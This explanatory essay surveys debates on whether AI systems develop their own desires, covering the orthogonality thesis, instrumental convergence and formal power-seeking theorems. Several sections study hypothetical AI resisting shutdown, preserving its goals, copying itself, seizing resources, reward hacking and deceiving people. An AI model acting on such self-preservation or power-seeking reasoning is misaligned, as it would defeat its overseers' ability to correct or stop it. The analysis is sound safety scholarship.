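1. An agent needs desires as well as beliefs in order to act.
2. It can acquire beliefs by learning, because the world can confirm or refute them. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window.
3. The world can't confirm or refute a desire, so a new desire must come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
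4. A general agent needs "productive" desires, which can direct its behaviour in many different situations.
5. A desire can't produce another desire that is more productive than itself.
6. Therefore, an agent with only unproductive desires can't become a general agent by itself.

A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and in other places it will produce other desires. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce only desires about that board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish this from a desire to win chess matches, which would lead an AI with enough knowledge of the world to try to persuade people to play against it. A desire to make as many paper clips as possible is more productive still,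 since almost any situation could help or hinder it. An AI with this desire would learn chess if it believed beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips.

Jebari and Lundborg reject an example from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* for the same reason. In the example, a computer controls a character in a maze and scores points when the character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character, and the computer learns to avoid it, which Tegmark describes as acquiring a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves scores best. If it had learned self-preservation, it would also avoid other predators in the maze.

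This is a useful test, but its result would depend on the training. A program that has practised in one maze may well walk into a new predator, while one that has practised in thousands of mazes with different predators may avoid it. The second program would have acquired a more productive desire, and the question is whether the argument rules that out.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, the AI safety researcher who divided goal-directedness into six abilities, thinks Jebari and Lundborg's third premise is wrong. He accepts that agents form instrumental goals by deriving them from other desires, but he argues that desires can also arise when something modifies the system itself. An AI that learns the computer game StarCraft begins with random parameters and no desires. Training changes the parameters until the AI tries to win. The AI could not have acquired its first desire if every desire had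 to come from an earlier one.

The obvious answer is that training is an outside influence, which the premise allows. Jebari and Lundborg treat evolution this way, describing selection pressure as a kind of programmer. Ngo argues that whether training counts as outside depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. Training is external if the agent is only the network that picks the moves, but internal if the agent also includes the procedure that updates the network. He therefore sees little substance in Jebari and Lundborg's distinction between a specialised agent that turns into a general one and researchers who build a general agent without realising it.

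The argument does hold for a system whose desires are fixed and which gains only information, such as AlphaZero after training. But developers mostly make AI more capable by training it further, and the argument does not show what desires that training will produce. AlphaZero's goal stayed narrow because every adjustment in training depended on its results at a single game. A system trained on many kinds of tasks could acquire broader goals, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training for hard tasks will produce wants.

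Ngo also objects to calling AlphaZero superintelligent, and would say only that it is very good at chess. Jebari and Lundborg apply the word to any system that beats all humans at satisfying its own desires, however specialised those desires are. According to Ngo, they misquote Legg and Hutter's definition as being about how well an agent achieves "its goals". The original concerns goals in general, so an agent that can do only one thing scores badly. Ngo argues that if we measured each system against its own goal alone, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent, because it can stay inert for longer than people, who have to eat and sleep. Used this way, the word has no connection with planning, memory or the other faculties people associate with intelligence.

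Ngo has a similar complaint about unproductive desires. Jebari and Lundborg attribute narrow desires to a robot vacuum cleaner, such as a desire to change direction when it bumps into something, but not a desire to clean the room. Ngo would not call these desires, since he thinks we can explain the machine's behavior just as well by saying that its designers built it to clean rooms. He regards this as mainly a dispute about words.

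Ngo and his opponents agree that we need to keep agency separate from intelligence. He thinks this will require a better definition of intelligence than Legg and Hutter's.

### General intelligence with drives of its own

Other researchers think that general intelligence, unlike narrow skill, requires drives of its own. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) uses animals as his model because they are the only general intelligence that exists. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost every situation it meets. Animals have intrinsic drives such as hunger, thirst and curiosity. More specific drives, such as avoiding risk, develop from a few basic ones, notably self-preservation. He argues that an agent without such drives could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world.

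Minai concludes that developers face a trade-off between safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue internally generated goals. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all 13 of the performance attributes he lists, because otherwise it would constantly need instructions. But an agent creative enough to handle surprises could also find ways to deceive people, and lifelong learning could erase the good behaviour its developers gave it. He therefore expects "bounded alignment" at best, where an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

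The waiter is a weaker example than Minai suggests. If the kitchen runs out of fish, the robot has to work out what else to offer, and if a child drops a toy, it has to avoid tripping. It generates both goals internally, but both help it to serve the customers. Even protecting itself would be an instrumental goal, because a broken robot can't serve them. Minai allows that a user may specify the ultimate goal and leave the agent to find the sub-goals. His stronger conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI. A system that matched skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but worked entirely on someone else's behalf, would be an AGI by most definitions but not by his.

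The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that a true AGI would be a person. By thinking he means creating explanations, and he believes every thinker must do this by making guesses and criticising them, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. By contrast, he says, programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by narrowing the programs' search ever further to continuations likely to reach a fixed goal. AlphaZero fits this description, since it beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions per second. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also choose not to win, play the most interesting continuation or invent a new game.

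Deutsch's main reason is that nobody can specify in advance what a good new explanation will look like. Thinkers therefore search for one without a predetermined objective, creating and revising their objectives as they go. If he is right, developers can't produce an AGI by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he calls AI and AGI "almost the opposite of one another", because an AI must obey and humans are fundamentally disobedient. He thinks building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life.

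Deutsch argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, subject to limits of speed and memory that technology could remove, because any universal computer can perform the computations of any other. On this view, self-direction would arrive with AGI, and an ASI would only be a person who thinks faster and remembers more. Minai finds drives much earlier, in animals far less capable than people. If either is right, desires arise earlier than the popular claim says.

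### Whether open-ended work needs self-given goals

Both arguments assume that an agent can't handle open-ended tasks with only the goals that others give it. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), whether an agent needs to generate its own goals is one of the most contested questions in the field.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about their location. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness might have to follow conversations to predict the next mess, and encourage children to make less mess. The paper cites AlphaZero as a small-scale example. It learned openings, attack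 and defence from the outcomes of games alone, whereas earlier work on Go had often treated such abilities as separate problems. But a kitchen is far more complicated than a Go board, so the extension to general intelligence remains a conjecture.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) broadly agrees. It accepts that an agent needs motivation, because prediction alone doesn't rank any outcome as better than another. But a reward could provide that ranking without biological needs, as long as the reward reflects real-world usefulness. On this account, staying alive requires intelligence because it is difficult, so other difficult tasks might also require intelligence.

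Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, is closer to Deutsch. He suggests that the ability to create new objectives may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence. He models this with a "subjective function", which depends on the agent's internal state and determines which goals the agent pursues. Such an agent chooses its goals, but this leaves open where its subjective function came from. In people, it came partly from evolution. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes agents as developing new goals while they pursue ones set by a programmer or, metaphorically, by mother nature. If inherited drives don't stop people's later goals from being their own, it is unclear why a programmer's goal should stop an artificial agent's later goals from being its own.

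Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what language models do without a task. He ran six models from four companies as agents, three times each, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's notes from one cycle became input for the next. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents immediately set themselves projects. One run of OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and devised a search algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes. It then wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by working through the code, which it could not run. In the other 11 runs, the agents investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature.

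These models were far from superintelligent, so an AI can choose its own projects without being an ASI. It is less clear whether the agents gave themselves final goals. The prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the agents may have chosen projects to follow that instruction. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture rather than genuine self-awareness. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each kept to one pattern in all three runs, while Grok 4 showed a different pattern each time.

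Deutsch has since accepted a test that also involves choosing a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked about a GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence. But a system could pass by applying a standard its developers had given it, such as working on the problem whose solution would explain the most. Choosing quantum gravity would then be a subgoal of following that standard.

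Deutsch could reply that no fixed standard would survive the research, because scientists also revise their ideas of what a good explanation is. This point is serious for goals as vague as "understand the world", because a system with that goal has to decide for itself what counts as success, and at some point its interpretation is hard to distinguish from a goal of its own. For a task whose result someone else can check, such as winning at chess or serving dinner, the system seems to need only subgoals.

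## The paperclip maximiser: how intelligence and final goals are related

AlphaZero kept one goal while it improved from random moves to superhuman play, but it could reason only about the board. Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is about a machine whose goal is just as fixed but whose reasoning isn't limited to a game.

The paperclip maximiser is an AI whose makers have given it the final goal of producing paperclips. It repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people in ability, but its goal stays the same. It finds ways to make paperclips out of sand, water, air and eventually human bodies, and people are too slow to understand its strategy or stop it. In the end it turns the whole universe into paperclips.

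Bostrom meant the story to counter the assumption that a very intelligent machine would want what wise people want, such as knowledge or the good of others. The AI in the story doesn't hate anyone. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that people might be a threat to a superintelligent agent and are certainly a physical resource.

A more modest goal might not help. Bostrom also imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99% sure, and more tests would make it 99.9% sure. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the tests raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999. Even for this tiny gain, the agent will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests, provided the tests use up nothing it cares about and no other action scores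 higher. This depends on the agent always choosing the action with the highest expected score. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that an AI with limited time may do better to pick an action that is good enough, and such an agent could stop at 32.

The paperclip maximiser is an ASI that has a desire but did not choose its own goal. Its makers gave it the desire before it was superintelligent, and becoming more capable changes only how much damage the desire does, as on the stakes reading. Bostrom stipulated all this, so the story can't show that a real AI would keep its goal as it improved. He expects that it would, because giving up the goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

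### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim behind the story is the orthogonality thesis. According to Bostrom, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and goals up the side, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) give the example of chess computers of different strengths, which would all lie on one horizontal line because they share a goal and differ only in how well they pursue it.

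The thesis has several qualifications. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" in the thesis to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a goal that requires the agent to become less intelligent. A very simple program also couldn't represent a complicated goal, such as upholding maritime law. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom warns that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects human beings, might still be hard in practice, even if we knew how to build the intelligence.

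His main argument follows from his view of intelligence as a search for the best plan. Such a search can serve any goal, just as the same knowledge of chemistry can serve a pharmacist or a poisoner. Learning more chemistry would make either of them more effective without changing their goals.

Bostrom also argues that many human motives reflect the kind of animal we are. He says in the 2012 paper that an intelligent social species might show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation (quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. If we expect these motives in every intelligent being, that may be because the only examples we know are human.

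A third argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. This answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and therefore behave well. On Hume's view, an AI could believe that killing is wrong and remain unmoved if it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but as Bostrom writes in a note to his 2014 book, which Müller and Cannon quote, his thesis can draw support from that view without presupposing it. Even if believing an act to be wrong always gives an agent some motivation to avoid it, an agent with a strong enough desire for paperclips could feel that motivation and make paperclips anyway. The thesis requires only that such an agent could exist. To refute it, an opponent would have to show that high intelligence always brings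 certain beliefs, and that these always override whatever else the agent wants.

### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis pairs levels of intelligence with final goals, so it applies only to agents that have a final goal. We can't use it to determine whether a given system has one. A language model that answers every question better than any human might or might not have a final goal, and the thesis is compatible with both. Müller and Cannon raise the possibility that a superintelligent AI might lack motivation altogether, though they are unsure whether such an AI could exist.

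The thesis therefore does not support the threshold reading, according to which desires first appear when capability becomes superhuman. It also implies that greater intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. An AGI with the final goal of eradicating malaria could become an ASI and still have that goal.

But goals could still change in practice at the step from AGI to ASI. A carmaker can paint any model any colour, so a car's colour and its top speed are independent in principle. Yet if manufacturers painted most of their sports cars red, red cars would be faster on average. Similarly, the only training method that can produce an ASI might also give it new goals, or give it goals for the first time. The orthogonality thesis would remain true, and a prediction that desires would change at this step would be correct, but the training would have caused the change rather than the added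 intelligence.

People often go from claiming that a hostile superintelligence is possible to claiming that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that this switch exaggerates the chance of hostile AI, though it accepts that Bostrom's arguments refute the idea that AI is guaranteed to behave morally. The criticism is fair, because if nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, then a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is possible too, and the thesis doesn't establish how likely either is. To estimate that, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce.

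### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis under one interpretation, but object to its role in the usual argument that AI could lead to human extinction. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

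They think both premises are true but use the word "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about general intelligence like ours, only greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without examining that goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if "intelligence" is used in one sense throughout. A Go program with purely instrumental intelligence becomes dangerous only if it steps back from the board and considers its wider situation. They imagine a much-improved program, AlphaGo+++, which realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program capable of these thoughts could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. People often step back in this way. An adult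 playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe it. A Go-playing program will correctly conclude that keeping a promise is no better than breaking one if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" and the number of wins is the same. It may well agree that keeping promises is better in the sense of causing less suffering, but it has no reason to care.

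Häggström acknowledges that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He is sceptical, but concedes that his own case is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. He also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI's final goal might change as the AI reflects, until it settles on one of a limited number of stable goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the three moral claims together imply that it could settle on only one. In the intermediate case, developers would need to start the AI close to a good stable goal.

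The human examples show that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence would. But Müller and Cannon treat reflection on goals as part of general intelligence, and they illustrate it with things that ordinary people do. If they are right, an AGI could already revise its goals, and an ASI would only be better at it.

### Whether a goal keeps its meaning

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2020), Totschnig challenges the view that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He argues that this view wrongly separates what an agent wants from how it understands the world.

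Part of his argument concerns what a goal means. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asked whether an object still counts as a paperclip once the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who could clip it. If the AI decided that it didn't, it would have a reason to spare some of the universe. More precise wording wouldn't settle the matter for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Someone given an old instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to abandon the instruction as impossible or work out what the people who wrote it would have wanted if they had known that phlogiston doesn't exist.

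Many cases of this kind involve only a change of belief. If the travel assistant learns that clocks in Lisbon are an hour behind those in Madrid, it may book a different flight, but its goal is still to get the traveller there by nine. A goal about phlogiston is a harder case because phlogiston doesn't exist. The agent has to choose a replacement, and the original goal doesn't determine which. Totschnig is right that designers can't fully control this choice in advance.

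Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. The weak point is the step from understanding to caring, because an AI could know that people expect goals to have a justification and still go on making paperclips without one.

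The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a similar point to Häggström, asking why the paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for this reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer defends the theory by definition, so it doesn't show whether actual machines would have stable goals or goals they would drop for worthier ones.

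Häggström does allow that a true paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Suppose a more powerful AI orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser would therefore obey and rewrite its own goal. The new goal would be self-given, but the maximiser would have adopted it entirely to serve the goal its makers gave it, so a self-given goal is not always a sign of independence.

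Dennis agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may well change their goals, but her reason is more mundane. An agent's model of the world is never perfect, so the agent may do something that changes its goal without predicting that effect. She disagrees that an agent with a fixed goal can't be fully autonomous. An AI whose highest goal was to serve humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then turn to something else, and she expects many lay people would call it fully autonomous. Segerdahl (2022), writing on an ethics blog he edits, has the impression that philosophers in this debate treat it as a norm to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether that is a meaningful aim.

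Totschnig expects goals to change in any AI with a general understanding of the world, and he attributes that understanding to systems of "human-equivalent (or greater) capability". Like Müller and Cannon, he therefore places the change at the level of AGI. He contrasts such systems with self-driving cars, which can't learn about anything outside road traffic. Dennis's reason applies at any level of capability, because every agent has an imperfect model and a weaker agent's model is likely to be worse.

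### Whether intelligence can work without values

Francis Heylighen's objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and denies that intelligence and values can be separated at all. He bases it on the frame problem, which is that an agent can't examine every course of events that might be relevant to its decision. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer written with a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of these possibilities, and Heylighen argues that it uses its values to select which ones to consider.

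Heylighen says that language models acquire such values from human writing. They construct an answer by choosing plausible next words, and what is plausible depends partly on what the writers of their training texts considered acceptable. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a language model would discuss machinery and materials, but it would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make this a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

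He thinks an AI that judged everything by one goal would face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds, and how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to part of this argument. Chess also has too many possibilities to explore them all, and AlphaZero copes by learning which moves are worth exploring. Yet its only goal is to win, and everything it learned about good and bad positions came from pursuing that goal. If its designers had rewarded losing, it would have learned to treat different things as relevant. Heylighen could reply that shortcuts for a board game don't carry over to the open world, which may be true, but this shows only that an agent needs some sense of relevance,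 which could serve many different final goals. An agent can also be dangerous without being able to deal with every possible obstacle.

His argument about language models is more convincing as a claim about likelihood. Models that learn from human writing probably do start with something like ordinary human standards, which makes the paperclip story a poor prediction of how they would behave. But developers also train models with rewards, and Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to earn its reward without doing what its designers intended. We would need experiments to find out whether models keep their human standards after a large amount of such training.

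On Heylighen's account, reaching AGI, ASI or any other level of capability doesn't change a system's goals. He attributes intrinsic values to natural selection for survival and reproduction, and thinks that language models only take on goals from their users. He also rejects Bostrom's view that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. He warns instead about AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread most successfully, and they might start to compete with people for electricity. Such agents wouldn't need to be especially intelligent, since even a bacterium that changes direction when food becomes scarcer has simple values in Heylighen's sense. A superintelligence that people had selected only for its usefulness would presumably have no values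 of its own.

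## Models of power-seeking: what greater capability changes

If Heylighen is wrong to reject instrumental convergence, an AI's behaviour could change as it becomes more capable, even if its final goals stay the same. Several researchers have stated the thesis mathematically, which makes it easier to see what it assumes and how much it predicts.

### Means that serve almost any end

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's opening example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself and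 takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot does these things because they help it win at chess, even though nobody programmed it to do them.

AlphaZero also tries to win at chess but does none of this, because it can't reason about anything beyond the board. So breadth of understanding matters more here than skill at chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to share. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of π would have a reason to pursue all of them.

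| Instrumental goal | How it would help to calculate π |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The AI can't calculate anything after someone shuts it down |
| Goal preservation | If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop working on π |
| Cognitive enhancement | It could find faster methods of calculation |
| Better technology | It could build faster computers |
| Resource acquisition | More electricity and hardware would produce more digits |

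Omohundro (2013) points out in *rational agents have universal drives* that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that an agent can usually get better results with more of them.

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. He also gives an exception to the idea that agents seek cognitive enhancement. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, for which it has little further use.

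The instrumental convergence argument applies only to an agent that already has a final goal. Omohundro writes about "goal-seeking systems", and Bostrom about agents with any of a wide range of final goals. A system that only answers questions and wants nothing has no instrumental reason to seek survival or money, whether its capability is human-level or superhuman. We can't infer from instrumental convergence, or from the orthogonality thesis, whether a given system has goals.

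It does allow a more capable agent to acquire new instrumental desires. An AI that discovers it needs more electricity to calculate π will want more electricity, but only as a means to that goal.

### A choice between one outcome and many

A simple example shows how capability could make an agent's behaviour more predictable. Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches of a decision tree. The first leads to a single outcome, such as being permanently switched off. On the second, the agent keeps running and can choose among k outcomes. We don't know the agent's preferences, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution.

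There are k + 1 outcomes in all, and each has the same chance of being the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first branch only if its favourite is the single outcome there, which has probability 1/(k + 1). It therefore takes the second branch with probability k/(k + 1). This is 67% if the second branch has two outcomes, 90% if it has nine and 99% if it has 99.

If greater capability opens up more outcomes, we can predict more confidently that the agent will avoid being switched off, even though its final goals haven't changed and we know no more about them. Someone who watched only its behaviour could easily conclude that it had developed an instinct for survival.

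But most of the increase comes early. Going from one outcome to nine raises the probability by 40 percentage points, and going from nine to 99 adds only nine more. Beyond that, further outcomes can add at most one point in total. A system that matched skilled humans at most cognitive tasks could surely do more than nine different things, so in this example an AGI would already show nearly the whole effect. The number of outcomes also depends on what people allow the system to do. A modestly capable AI with a company credit card might have more options than a brilliant one that can only send text to a single researcher.

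The example is an illustration, and it makes several assumptions that may be false of real AI systems:

- The agent has preferences among the outcomes.
- We have no reason to expect it to prefer any outcome to any other, and its view of one tells us nothing about its view of the rest. If the k outcomes are slightly different shades of grey paint, an agent that dislikes one will probably dislike them all, and the probability falls back towards 50%.
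- The agent always identifies its favourite outcome and succeeds in bringing it about.
- The second branch costs nothing to reach and carries no risk.
- The agent cares only about the outcome, not about how it gets there.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a more general model based on Markov decision processes. In these, an agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much weight future rewards get. They ask what the best possible agent would do under many different reward functions, each representing a goal.

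They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and someone under physical restraint has little of it. The power of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it.
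- E is the average over the different reward functions.
- The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and if it shuts down, it stays in that state forever. On the right, it can reach two states and remain in whichever it prefers. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. On the left there are also two states, but the agent can remain in only one of them. The power there is about 0.58 for an agent that values the distant future almost as much as the present.

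Turner and colleagues prove that if one part of an environment contains a copy of another part, plus further options, then "most" reward functions favour going to the part with more options. "Most" here means that if we swap any reward function's rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the part with more options as favour the other part. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

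*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't act optimally. Its first example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and the best outcome requires staying alive in the other four, which is the same two-thirds as in the example above with k = 2.

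The extension works for any decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning that a change in its settings can redirect its choices from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If we can match every setting that favours the smaller set with n different settings that favour the larger one, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible opening moves, one of which is to climb down. For an agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other four moves as favour climbing down.

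Choosing an outcome at random meets this condition. A Pac-Man who chose at random would survive two times out of three without wanting to, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive. The theorem therefore covers procedures that have no goals, so it isn't evidence that a system has any.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will also be more retargetable, and that the tendency to seek power will therefore become stronger. This is plausible, since a method that can produce an agent for any of a thousand tasks can probably also produce agents with a thousand different goals. But retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the agent it produces. The theorem is therefore much less informative about the agent a developer did train than about the range of agents the developer could have trained.

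### Tarsney's version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about an agent's goals and environment. For instance, they represent every goal as a discounted sum of rewards. He instead uses ordinary decision trees, which contain the agent's choices, chance events, and final outcomes that the agent can value in any way. From each position in the tree, the agent can reach certain "lotteries", or sets of probabilities for the outcomes, and it prefers the position with the best lottery. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he is sceptical of the usual arguments that advanced AI would have to.

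To represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, he gives it a random utility function that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- It is regular, so we can't rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, which means there is no chance that the agent values every outcome equally.

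Tarsney includes the third condition because a system that valued all outcomes equally would in effect have no final goals, and he doesn't think it would count as an agent. So his version of the thesis that power is a convergent goal also assumes a system that already has final goals.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent with a random utility function must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

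Whether power is convergent depends on what it means for one position to give more power than another. Tarsney considers four definitions.

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends the range of B's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
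| Permuted inclusion | A would include B if we swapped some of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A would extend B in every direction if we swapped some of the outcomes | Strict |

Survival is an example of inclusion. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others by acting. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it.

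Interiority is the kind of power that money or computing capacity might provide. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a probability of 1/3. The agent's expected utility is 0.5. With more money, it could raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other two at 1/4 each. It would favour the best outcome, and its expected utility would rise to 0.625. Any other agent would also gain, unless it valued all three outcomes equally. To get the money, the first agent would accept a risk of up to 20% of ending up with the worst outcome.

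Real choices rarely meet the first two definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. The permuted definitions cover more cases by ignoring which outcomes an agent can affect. But permuted inclusion doesn't always make an agent more likely to choose the more powerful option. In Tarsney's example, one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option offers more choice, but both lotteries favour outcome 2. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first option and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

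### Why power can't rank every option

Tarsney proves that, without further information about a random agent's goals, no single measure of power can rank any two positions and predict which one the agent would probably choose.

His proof works for three or more outcomes but is easiest to follow with four. The first option lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three at a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

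Suppose an easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the last. It prefers the first option, because eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while the second option gives it only 5/6. A hard-to-please agent, which assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, prefers the second option because it raises the chance of that outcome to 1/2, compared with 1/3 under the first.

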